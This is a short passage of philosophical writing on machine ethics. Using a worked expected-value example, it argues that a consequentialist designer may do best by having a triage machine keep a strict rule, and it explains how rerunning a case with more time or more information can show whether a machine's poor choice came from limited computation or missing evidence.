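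Suppose a machine with a triage rule faces 1,000 emergencies, and in ten of them a quick calculation favors breaking the rule. The calculation is right in two cases, where breaking the rule would save five more people each time, and wrong in eight, where it would lead to two more deaths each time. Following the calculation would save 10 people and lose 16, so the designer should make the machine keep to the rule. With these stakes, following the calculation saves more lives on average only if it is right more than two times in seven. A strict rule can therefore be the best choice for a designer who cares only about consequences, and she needs records of earlier cases, or good simulations, to know whether it is.

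"Can" is also easier to define for a machine than for a person, because the designer knows the machine's memory, its information and the time it has. Stenseke worries that if a theory demands unrealistic calculations, we can't tell whether a harmful action resulted from a lack of competence or from a moral failing. With a machine, the designer can often find out by rerunning the case with only the time or only the information increased. If more time improves the choice, the machine lacked computation, and if more information does, it lacked evidence. If neither helps, the designer should check the machine's objective and whether its method could have found a better action.
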